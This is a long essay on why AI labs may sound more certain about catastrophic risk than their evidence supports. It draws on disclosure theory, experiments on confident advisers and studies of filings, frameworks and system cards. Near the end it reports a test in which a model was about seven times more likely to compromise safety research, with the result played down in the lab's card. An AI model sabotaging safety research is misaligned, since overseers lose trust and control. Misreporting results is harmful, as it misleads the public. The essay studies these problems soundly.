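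A single number also saves effort, because a decision-maker who plans for one future doesn't have to compare several. It can help a divided group coordinate, since members of Congress who otherwise disagree can argue from the same figure. Manski accepts that these benefits may be real in limited settings, but a group that coordinates on a wrong number will make a worse decision.

Those reasons concern the public good, but advisers also have private ones. In 1963 the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote that statistical agencies defended their figures more than was reasonable, because Congress might cut the budget of an office that admitted doubts. An AI lab that needs investors' money faces a similar risk if it admits doubts.

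British institutions show that officials can work with ranges. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as probabilities since 1996, and British ministries must give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. Manski couldn't explain why Washington was different. So the demand for single numbers seems to be a habit of particular institutions. The European Code of Practice is closer to the British approach, because it lets a lab forecast a range of dates.

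Researchers sometimes avoid doubt by giving a precise answer to a different question. Medical studies, for example, often report how many times more likely an illness is among people with some risk factor. In one of Manski's two imaginary cases, smoking raises the chance of lung cancer from 8% to 12%, and in the other from 0.008% to 0.012%. The ratio is 1.5 both times, although the first case involves a thousand times as many extra illnesses. When readers want to know whether an attacker would succeed, a lab does something similar by reporting a model's exact score on a multiple-choice biology test, even if the score is accurate.

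Critics of a lab can also claim more certainty than they have. Northwestern University (2026) quotes Manski accusing both mainstream and contrarian climate scientists of asserting more than the science can support. In a prize acceptance speech that June, Manski (2026) argued that people would change their behaviour if they became aware of the harm. That seems optimistic if his account of incentives is right, since the budget office's director apparently knew that his figure was rough and published it anyway. Manski also chose his cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

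### When silence is bad news

Economists treat the problem as a game between someone who has information and someone who wants it. Most of their theories make one of two assumptions, according to Kartik's paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In games of *verifiable disclosure*, the speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, while in games of *cheap talk* the speaker can say anything. A test score that outsiders could reproduce fits the first assumption fairly well, but a lab's overall verdict that risk is "low" is closer to the second.

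Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that all verifiable information should become known. For example, ten AI labs might have models with danger scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and each lab could publish its score or stay silent. If all ten stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 5.5, so the labs with scores of 1 to 5 would gain by publishing. The average among the silent labs would then be 8, so the labs with 6 and 7 would publish too. The lab with 8 would follow, then the lab with 9. Only the most dangerous lab would have nothing to gain from publishing, and readers could work out its score from its silence.

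This process, called *unravelling*, depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Publishing must be free, and readers must know that each lab has a score and agree on what it means. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities often disagree about what a score means.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some organisations will stay silent when disclosure itself harms them. A lab that publishes may have to reveal trade secrets, or details of a biology test that would help an attacker. Suppose publishing hurts a lab as much as having readers think its model is one point more dangerous. The labs with scores of 1 to 7 still publish, but the process then stops. Readers treat the three silent labs as an average of 9, and the lab with a score of 8 would gain nothing by correcting them, because the harm from publishing would cancel the one-point improvement. The lab with a score of 10 is better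 off than under full disclosure, because readers can't distinguish it from the other two.

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered readers who can't tell whether a firm knows anything. Suppose ten more labs exist that never ran the test and can't prove it, and that their models would have had the same spread of scores. Readers who meet a silent lab now have to consider that it may simply not know. The calculation settles with the labs at 7, 8, 9 and 10 staying silent alongside the ten that never tested. The average danger among these 14 labs is

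(55 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10) / 14 ≈ 6.4,

where 55 is the total for the untested models. The lab with a score of 10 therefore passes for a 6.4, and its untested neighbours suffer for its silence.

If outsiders gave labs the benefit of the doubt about unpublished results, labs would have a reason to keep them guessing about which tests were run. Labs' public statements would also look more certain than their private evidence. A lab that runs five tests and publishes only the three reassuring ones has not lied, but its readers don't see that the other two results conflict with those three. Requiring labs to list every test they had run, even without the results, would remove much of this benefit of the doubt.

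Disclosure theory assumes that readers are suspicious and infer what a lab has left out. If a lab publishes only the three good results out of five, readers who take them at face value would be more misled than the theory predicts, and the lab would have more reason to withhold the other two. *Unmitigated?* found widespread silence about AI risks among large companies, which suggests that investors don't punish silence enough to end it.

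### Why a lab might say only "low" or "high"

Withholding can't explain why a lab that does speak would use a vague word instead of a number. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) offers an explanation based on cheap talk. In its model, an adviser knows the truth but has somewhat different interests from the listener. The adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the listener can learn more when their interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found errors in part of the original proof but confirmed that equilibria of this kind exist.

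Suppose a lab knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while its readers know only that every value is equally likely. Readers want to act on the true value when they decide, for example, how many safeguards to demand. The lab wants them to act as if the value were 0.1 lower, but it doesn't want them to be badly wrong, since it would suffer from an accident too. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what readers do and what that side wants them to do.

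Readers can't rely on exact numbers when a lab has a reason to understate its risk. If readers believed whatever the lab reported, a lab with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. Once readers learned to add 0.1, the lab would report 0.3, and soon readers could learn nothing from the numbers.

Two words can remain informative if "low" means a risk from 0 to 0.7 and "high" means one from 0.7 to 1. Readers who hear "low" act on the middle of that range, 0.35, and readers who hear "high" act on 0.85. A lab whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like them to act on 0.6. Both words miss that target by 0.25, so the lab is indifferent between them. If its risk is below 0.7, "low" brings readers closer to what it wants, and above 0.7 "high" does, so the lab has no reason to use the wrong word.

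The boundary follows from that indifference. If it is at *t*, the lab's target of *t* − 0.1 has to lie halfway between the two readings, *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2:

*t* − 0.1 = (2*t* + 1)/4, which gives *t* = 0.7.

A third word would not be credible. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives a formula for this kind of game in which each range must be narrower than the one below it by four times the difference between what the two sides want. Here, four times that difference is 0.4. Three ranges that add up to 1 would need widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, the last of which is impossible. If the lab wanted readers to act only 0.01 lower, it could use up to seven words. If it wanted them to act at least 0.25 lower, readers could learn nothing from any statement it made.

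Distrust can therefore lead to coarse labels even when the lab isn't overconfident. The lab in the example knows its risk exactly, and its readers draw the right conclusion on average. But "low" covers 70% of the scale, so a lab can honestly give a model with a risk of 0.69 the same label as one with a risk of 0.01. Readers who don't know how wide the label is and imagine a risk of about 0.1 will be far too relaxed.

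The lab also loses by being distrusted. Before it knows its result, its expected loss is 0.041 if it can use only the two words, and 0.010 if it can commit to reporting the exact figure. Even a selfish lab therefore has some reason to hire an auditor whom readers believe.

*Signaling Games* (2007), a later survey by Sobel, explains that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth, like a job applicant who always wants the higher wage. Listeners may also ignore a speaker whose interests match theirs exactly, because a speaker nobody listens to has no reason to choose words carefully. But a speaker who can't credibly describe the level of two things can sometimes credibly rank them. For example, people might believe a lab that ranks its model's cyber risk above its biological risk, even if they wouldn't trust its figure for either.

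This game's weakest assumption, when applied to AI labs, is that the speaker knows the truth. The game therefore can't explain why a lab would feel surer than it should, only how knowledge gets lost between a lab and its readers. It also conflicts with Manski's account, in which an audience's demands produce a number that is too exact. His account better explains a lab that publishes "a 3.2% chance" of some disaster, while cheap talk better explains one that publishes "low". An executive who has lost track of the doubts could write either.

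### Pressure to warn and pressure to reassure

Liability and competition push in opposite directions. Suppose that leaving out a danger would cost a company $500 million in lawsuits if the danger became real, and that including the warning costs $1 million in lost business. The company should warn whenever the chance of the danger is above

1/500 = 0.2%.

At that level, an organisation with this kind of legal exposure will warn about almost everything, and readers won't be able to tell which dangers worry it.

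Suppose the company has a rival that admits no such danger, and that giving the warning would lose it a $50 million customer to that rival. The company then warns only if the chance is above 50/500, or 10%. This kind of competition should lead companies to give more assurance than the evidence supports, but only if customers prefer the more confident company, which experiments on competing advisers can test.

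The same lab could list many dangers in its prospectus and give false reassurance in its launch announcement. Its lawyers would control the prospectus, where omitting a risk could lead to legal costs, while its sales staff would write the announcement, where expressing doubt could reduce sales. A long list of dangers in one document is therefore no evidence that the lab avoids false reassurance in another.

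Competition could also lead a lab to exaggerate danger as advertising. In the cheap-talk example, a lab that wanted readers to act as if the risk were 0.1 higher would put the boundary at 0.3 instead of 0.7, so that "high" covered most of the scale. Readers might therefore be able to infer from the boundary which way a lab wants to push them, but only if the lab discloses where it is.

These accounts all rest on assumptions about what a lab knows and wants, which the theorists did not measure at any AI company. The accounts can explain how pressure might lead a lab to sound confident, but they can't show that it led to a particular statement. If a lab writes that catastrophic risk is low, its staff may have lost the doubts while summarising, or given an impatient board the verdict it asked for. The lab may have withheld two bad results, or it may use "low" for anything under 0.7. It may also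 believe what it wrote and be right. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need the earlier drafts, a list of every test the lab ran and the lab's definition of "low".

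## Experiments on whether audiences reward confident advice

If audiences push AI labs to sound surer than they are, those audiences must prefer confidence to honest doubt. Psychologists have tested that preference using advice about shares, body weights, car accidents, sport and unemployment. People favour confident advisers when they can't easily check the advice. But they usually accept advice that comes with a range or a probability, so a lab may lose less by admitting doubt than it expects.

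### Confident advisers win customers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chance that each of 24 invented stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other always predicted the same direction but with 15 percentage points more confidence, giving an 80% chance where the first gave 65%. Both got the direction right for 18 of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students still preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), and most thought that this adviser knew more.

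The students may not have been drawn to confidence as such. Suppose the calibrated adviser said 75% every time and the other said 90%. A common way to score forecasts is to add up the squared errors, with a lower total being better:

calibrated: 18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75² = 4.50

overconfident: 18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90² = 5.04

The overconfident adviser had the worse total but was closer to the truth on 18 of the 24 stocks. A student who compared the two advisers stock by stock could easily miss how much the other six stocks worsened that total. The students also seem to have had no money at stake in their choice.

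Buyers of advice had money at stake in the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011). Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a New Scientist report on Moore's work, describes the market. In each of eight rounds, volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and each bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had picked. More confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers learned to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

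When each buyer faced a single adviser and could only buy or refuse, the advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell. But their answers did not become more precise from round to round, the way they had when advisers competed. Competition therefore increased existing overconfidence. Radzevick and Moore found the same effect of competition when some advisers were better than others.

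This is the best experimental support for the idea that a lab might play down a danger to avoid losing a customer to a more confident rival. However, Moore's buyers had little to judge by except confidence and past results. An AI lab's customers can try its models and compare prices, so confidence should matter less to them when they choose a product. If they consider catastrophic risk at all, they have hardly more to judge by than Moore's buyers did.

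### When errors come to light

Confidence can backfire once people see that it was misplaced. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) tested this with invented testimony. In the second experiment, 103 people read about two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The error was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness had been sure without good reason. After learning of it, participants found the unconfident witness more credible, according to the British Psychological Society.

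In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence about how well the two match. This rule is sensible because people who know more about a subject are often surer of their answers, but it fails when people never get that evidence.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could get that evidence. Participants, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each could then revise the estimate after receiving advice from an invented adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their answer, and unconfident ones 30% sure. Half of each kind were right five times in a row, and the other half were wrong all five times.

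In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the five photographs. They rated the confident adviser who kept being wrong lowest, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for an unconfident adviser who was just as wrong. Among accurate advisers, they rated the confident one slightly higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67 for the unconfident one.

In the second study, 377 people either saw after each round whether the adviser had been right, never saw it, or could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy. The table shows how far they moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely.

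| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When people had free information, they followed advisers who had been right more than those who had been wrong, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Without information, people followed confident advisers much more than unconfident ones, and accurate advisers had no advantage over inaccurate ones.

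People were also less likely to check a confident adviser. When the information was for sale, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. If investors behave the same way, a lab that sounds confident would get more trust and less scrutiny.

People's ratings of an adviser did not always match how closely they followed the advice. Participants rated a confident adviser of unknown accuracy well below one they had seen to be right (3.54 against 4.41), but they followed the advice of both about equally closely. Investors who say in a survey that they distrust AI labs may therefore still act on what the labs tell them.

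Even good feedback doesn't fully protect people from advisers who misstate their confidence. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots on a screen were moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers, some of them systematically overconfident or underconfident. Participants learned the right answer after every trial and adjusted to each adviser, but they often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to a particular piece of advice. This happened even in a second experiment where the researchers described each adviser's characteristics to them. An investor could likewise know that a lab tends to overstate its confidence and still fail to discount its latest claim enough.

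### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Most of these experiments compared a very sure adviser with a less sure one, so they don't show whether people dislike the adviser's hesitation or the uncertainty in the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted the results of basketball or baseball games for money. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets. Some advisers began with "I am not sure but", while others spoke plainly. Separately, some gave a flat prediction, such as a Chicago Cubs win, and others gave a range or a probability, such as a 57% chance of a Cubs win.

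In experiments described in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), participants marked down advisers who said they were unsure. They did not mark down advice given as a range, and they rated advice given as a probability above a flat prediction. The exception was "probably", which they liked less than a flat prediction. When people chose between an adviser who gave flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances, more than 80% picked the one who gave chances.

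These results fit better with Price and Stone's than they first appear to. Price and Stone's students chose between two advisers who both gave probabilities, and they preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons likewise found that people rated probabilities more favorably, relative to flat predictions, when the probabilities were high. An adviser who wants to be popular should therefore give a probability higher than the evidence supports. This incentive would lead AI labs to give overprecise probabilities of safety, but it would not explain why a lab gives no probability at all.

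Ratings don't show whether people act on advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 more studies, with 17,615 participants. People made a prediction, saw a forecast, and then chose whether to keep their own number or use the forecast. Some saw only a best guess, such as that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

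In the sports studies, people were about three percentage points more likely to use the forecast when it came with a range. The range made people less willing to follow the advice in only one of the 12 studies. The effect is small and could have been chance in several studies, but the results are good evidence against a large penalty for giving a range.

Advisers may think audiences punish them for giving ranges even if audiences don't. Van Zant (2021) points out that advisers, unlike people who decide in private, have to consider what their audience wants, so their advice can differ from what they believe. Gaertig and Simmons cite research suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to be penalized for expressing doubt. A lab could likewise try to sound certain because it mistakenly thinks its audience demands certainty.

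Some people do want single numbers, though, and they may be the ones who must pass the advice on. Sex, Drugs and Economics draws on its author's work making population projections for local councils, and reports that planners usually want one total for each year. They know the future is uncertain but have trouble explaining this to elected decision-makers. A fund manager who has to justify buying a lab's shares, or an official who has to brief a minister, could want a single figure for the same reason. The experiments on sports fans don't test this, because the participants didn't have to defend the advice to anyone else.

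### Ranges and words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal warnings. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000. Some readers saw only that figure, while others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

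The table combines results from four such experiments, with 4,249 participants in total. It shows how much readers' trust differed from that of readers who saw only the figure, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

| How readers learned of the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range around the estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
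| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people behind it. The sentence reduced trust in both. But the sentence also told readers less than the range did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers. Readers have good reason to rely less on a figure if they learn that it might be wrong but not by how much.

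Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

Readers often missed the mildest hedges. Putting "estimated" or "around" before a number did not make it seem less certain. A similar study described in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found that "may" and "possibly" did not affect how credible statements seemed. These words are common in the risk factors in a prospectus, so a lab can probably hedge this way for its lawyers without losing readers' trust or making them much more aware of the risk.

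Readers also paid little attention to the width of a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not clearly change, and trust in the number rose slightly for the narrower range. An honest lab that gives a wide range would therefore lose little trust compared with a rival whose range is too narrow, though the rival would lose none, because few readers would notice the error.

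### What carries over to AI labs

Unemployment figures estimate something that already exists, using a known method, whereas a lab's estimate of catastrophic risk is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about untested dangers. Ranges may do more harm in estimates of this second kind. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Gaertig and Simmons included COVID-19 deaths in one of their studies and found that people were no less willing to follow a forecast given as a range. The two findings are compatible, since people can follow a forecast while trusting scientists less.

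An honest range for catastrophic risk could also be much wider than those in the experiments. The widest range van der Bles and colleagues used was a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, where the top is about 13 times the bottom. If a lab put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 0.01% and 1%, the top would be 100 times the bottom, and readers might conclude that the lab knew nothing.

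Investors and regulators may judge confidence better than students do. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who think reflectively see a moderately confident forecaster as more expert than a highly confident one, unless the situation seems certain. Forecasters who were less confident on average could also look more expert, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. A lab that calls every risk "low" would miss that advantage. But people often want leaders to show confidence. *When leaders disclose uncertainty* describes a study in which people advised others to make overly optimistic predictions instead of accurate ones.

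The most important difference is feedback. In the laboratory, people could find out within seconds that an adviser was wrong. Readers of a claim about catastrophic risk may never find out. The ratings from Sah and colleagues' second study give a rough idea of how much this matters. When participants learned nothing about accuracy, sounding sure raised an adviser's credibility by 0.34 points. When they saw that the adviser was always wrong, sounding sure lowered it by 0.59 points. An adviser who is wrong and cares only about credibility therefore gains from false confidence as long as the chance of exposure, *p*, satisfies

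0.34 × (1 − *p*) > 0.59 × *p*, which gives *p* < 0.37.

Suppose again that a lab puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 100. If only a catastrophe can expose the error, the chance of exposure is 1% in the first year and reaches 37% only after about 45 years. To deter false confidence in the first year, the loss of credibility would have to be 99 times as large as the gain. These figures come from students guessing weights, so they are only illustrative, but no plausible change to them would make the penalty matter much at a 1% chance of exposure.

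A catastrophe would hurt the lab far more than a loss of credibility would, which should deter a lab that knows the true risk. But a lab that sincerely believes its own figure of 1 in 10,000 will think a catastrophe is 100 times less likely than it is, so it will see little reason to be more careful.

Some feedback can arrive before a disaster. Dated forecasts of AI capability can fail publicly, and outside reviewers can find faults in a lab's tests. Outside an experiment, one person who checks a lab's claims can also tell everyone else. Even if only 35% of readers checked a confident lab's claims, and did so independently, the chance that at least one of ten readers would check is about 99%. But this helps only when readers can check the claim, and nobody can look up the true probability of a catastrophe.

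In Tenney and colleagues' study, witnesses' errors about one matter damaged their credibility on another. This suggests that checking a lab's small claims could partly substitute for checking its larger judgements. System cards contain many small claims that outsiders can test, such as a benchmark score or how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If a lab was confidently wrong about one of these, people might trust its larger judgements less too. That would give labs a reason to be careful about small claims, but a lab could also build a good record on them and then use the trust this earned to overstate its confidence about catastrophic risk.

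## Studies of large sets of company filings and safety documents

Shareholders can sue a company that hides a danger, so company filings should show signs of legal caution. Accounting researchers who compared thousands of filings found that riskier companies warn more, and that companies with an optimistic tone face more lawsuits. Studies of AI labs' safety documents are newer and cover far fewer texts. They find that labs seldom state what result would have changed their conclusion about safety, and often leave out how uncertain their test results are.

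### Risk factors in annual reports

The SEC has required most public companies to include risk factors in their annual reports since late 2005. Critics expected little from the rule because companies don't have to estimate how likely a danger is or what it would cost. Some of the text deserves the criticism, such as the gunmaker Remington's warning to investors in its 2009 report about weather and "other Acts of God".

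In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether the risk sections of annual reports carry any information. They used software to count all the words and more than 300 risk-related terms in 9,076 annual reports for fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The average risk section had 4,902 words, about a tenth of the report. They compared the counts with signs of risk that investors could already see, such as the company's debt and the swings in its share price over the previous year.

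Riskier companies wrote longer risk sections. By these estimates, a company at the 90th percentile for share-price swings would use about 32% more risk terms than an otherwise similar company at the 10th percentile. Companies with more debt also gave more of the section to financial risk. But all the measures together, along with industry and year, explained only a third of the variation in how much companies wrote. A model that also included the previous year's risk section explained about 80%. Earlier research had found that companies rarely delete warnings, so an old warning is weak evidence of what a company worries about now.

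Investors seem to read the new material. When a risk section was longer than expected, returns on the company's shares tended to be lower around the filing date, and their price swung more over the following year. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found a similar pattern when companies updated their risk factors between annual reports. Executives therefore have a financial reason to leave a danger out. But the lower returns don't show that investors punish candour, since investors who learn of a new danger would also sensibly pay less for a share.

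This method would not work for catastrophic risk. Share-price swings measure danger to shareholders, but nobody has a comparable measure of the danger that a model will cause mass deaths. A researcher could count the words in every lab's warnings and still not know whether the labs with the most dangerous models warned the most.

### Specific warnings and optimistic tone

The length of a risk section is a crude measure of disclosure, because a company can write a lot without telling readers anything about itself. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how specific the risk factors in US annual reports were. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, dates, percentages and sums of money, then divided the total by the length of the section. When risk factors were more specific, investors reacted more strongly to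 the reports and financial analysts were better able to assess the company's risk.

To take an invented example, the sentence "Our models may act in unexpected ways" contains none of these items, while "In March 2026 a model we were testing in Dublin moved $40,000 without permission" contains a date, a place and a sum of money. The second sentence is more useful to a reader, but it would get the same score if the company had made it up.

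*Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation* (Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman, 2011) compared the earnings announcements of companies that shareholders had sued with those of others in similar economic circumstances, measuring optimism by counting positive and negative words. The sued companies' announcements had been unusually optimistic, and plaintiffs had targeted the more optimistic statements. The risk of a lawsuit was even higher when executives had also sold unusually large amounts of their own shares.

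Managers who are too optimistic may also make worse decisions, so their wording might not have caused all of the extra lawsuits. Still, the study gives lawyers a good reason to tone down what executives write for investors. The study applies less well to claims about catastrophe, because shareholders usually sue after a share price falls, and false reassurance about a catastrophe may never make the price fall.

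### The spread of AI warnings

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two unrelated to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to over 43% in those for 2024, with most of the rise after 2022.

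About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not when describing their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a bank that doesn't use AI can still lose money to criminals who do. The difference is also consistent with lawyers adding a warning whenever doing so has little downside.

Two of the researchers then labelled by hand 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. The average filing had 11 sentences about legal risks, such as new regulation, and five about risks to society. The researchers found generic language in all three groups but did not measure how much of the text was generic. They also had no label for how likely a company considered a risk, so their results can't show whether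 companies became more or less confident.

None of the 50 filings mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, though Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all in the sample, have published safety frameworks on them. The difference may be innocent, because companies only have to tell investors about risks material to the business, and a company as large as Microsoft can argue that a remote catastrophe is not material. Companies are still legally free to disclose such a risk, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

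### Scores for safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to study than risk factors because there are few of them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. One researcher initially scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked every score for consistency. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

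The scale ran from 0%, for a subject the framework never mentions, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Anthropic got 34% overall, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and a company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would still get only 54%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the version it released in February 2026.

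Companies did badly on the criteria that concern uncertainty. None stated the largest probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-million chance of that. Most companies described their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help would be meaningful. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds.

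xAI's draft framework set numerical capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of cyber ability. The final framework, published that August, replaced them with vaguer language. The timing doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds, but without them the company no longer has to announce that a model has crossed one.

Raters can also become an audience that demands certainty. Stelling and colleagues gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". This is harmless on its own, because a lab can make a firm promise while admitting doubt about the danger. But some of their criteria require proof in advance that safeguards meet the company's own thresholds, and no company scored above 50% on any of these. If investors started to rely on such ratings, a lab could gain by overstating what its safeguards can do. The researchers also gave credit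 for stating the assumptions behind measures to keep a model under control, which should encourage candour, but ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this.

### Evidence in reports on individual models

Unlike frameworks, which contain promises, system cards are supposed to contain evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that lists what outsiders need to know to judge a test of chemical or biological knowledge. For most tests, two analysts separately decided whether the card met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. They settled disagreements with a third colleague and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the results.

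Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No card met the remaining seven. One criterion requires a measure of uncertainty and the number of times the test was run. On a test of virology skills that all three companies used, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals. Another criterion requires the company to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's danger, and none of the three did so concretely.

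These omissions can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When the analysts added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. That version required a model to pick one correct answer. When the test's developer later ran a harder version that required a model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show this difference. OpenAI could not have followed the developer's recommended method, which was published only after OpenAI's report.

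AI Lab Watch complains more broadly that companies don't explain why their results for the same generation of models imply safety. For example, OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities partly because they solved too few professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been worrying. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest steps towards a weapon. It supported this with six multiple-choice tests and mentioned open-ended testing, but did not share the results of the open-ended testing.

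The STREAM analysts partly defend the labs. They argue that the science of testing is young, so a company may have good reason to weigh all the evidence together instead of tying its verdict to one score, and that such a judgement is hard to describe in advance. They still think companies should publish examples of results that would have raised their estimate of the risk, even if the examples aren't binding. This seems right, because a lab that can't name any such result has little basis for calling its verdict a finding.

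Doubts sometimes appear in parts of a system card where most readers won't look. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open the documents are and whether outsiders can verify them. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results because those results depended on private testing methods or very large computing budgets.

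The card also included tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula objected that Anthropic had reported this and other declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A sevenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers would need the underlying rates to judge how misleading the headline was. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas. Whatever led Anthropic to present the results this way therefore probably affects other labs too.

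### General doubts and overall grades

Labs admit uncertainty more freely when they write about AI in general. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, taking the top 25 search results from each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety". De and Lima developed the coding scheme, and De then applied it to the whole set. They interpreted the language instead of scoring it, so they have no measure of how much uncertainty each company expressed.

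The companies described safety as work that is never finished and stressed that AI is unpredictable. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that such statements give the companies leeway for failures. That may well be right, but OpenAI's sentence is also true, and a company with nothing to excuse could have written it. The researchers set out to study how corporate language maintains power, and their method can't easily distinguish an excuse from an honest admission.

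A lab can also call AI unpredictable without committing itself to anything, but admitting doubt about a particular test could delay a release. The many general admissions of doubt are therefore poor evidence that labs are candid about particular models.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and a survey of the companies. None of the categories measures whether a company's confidence matches its evidence. The table compares the results with those of Stelling and colleagues for the five companies that both studies rated.

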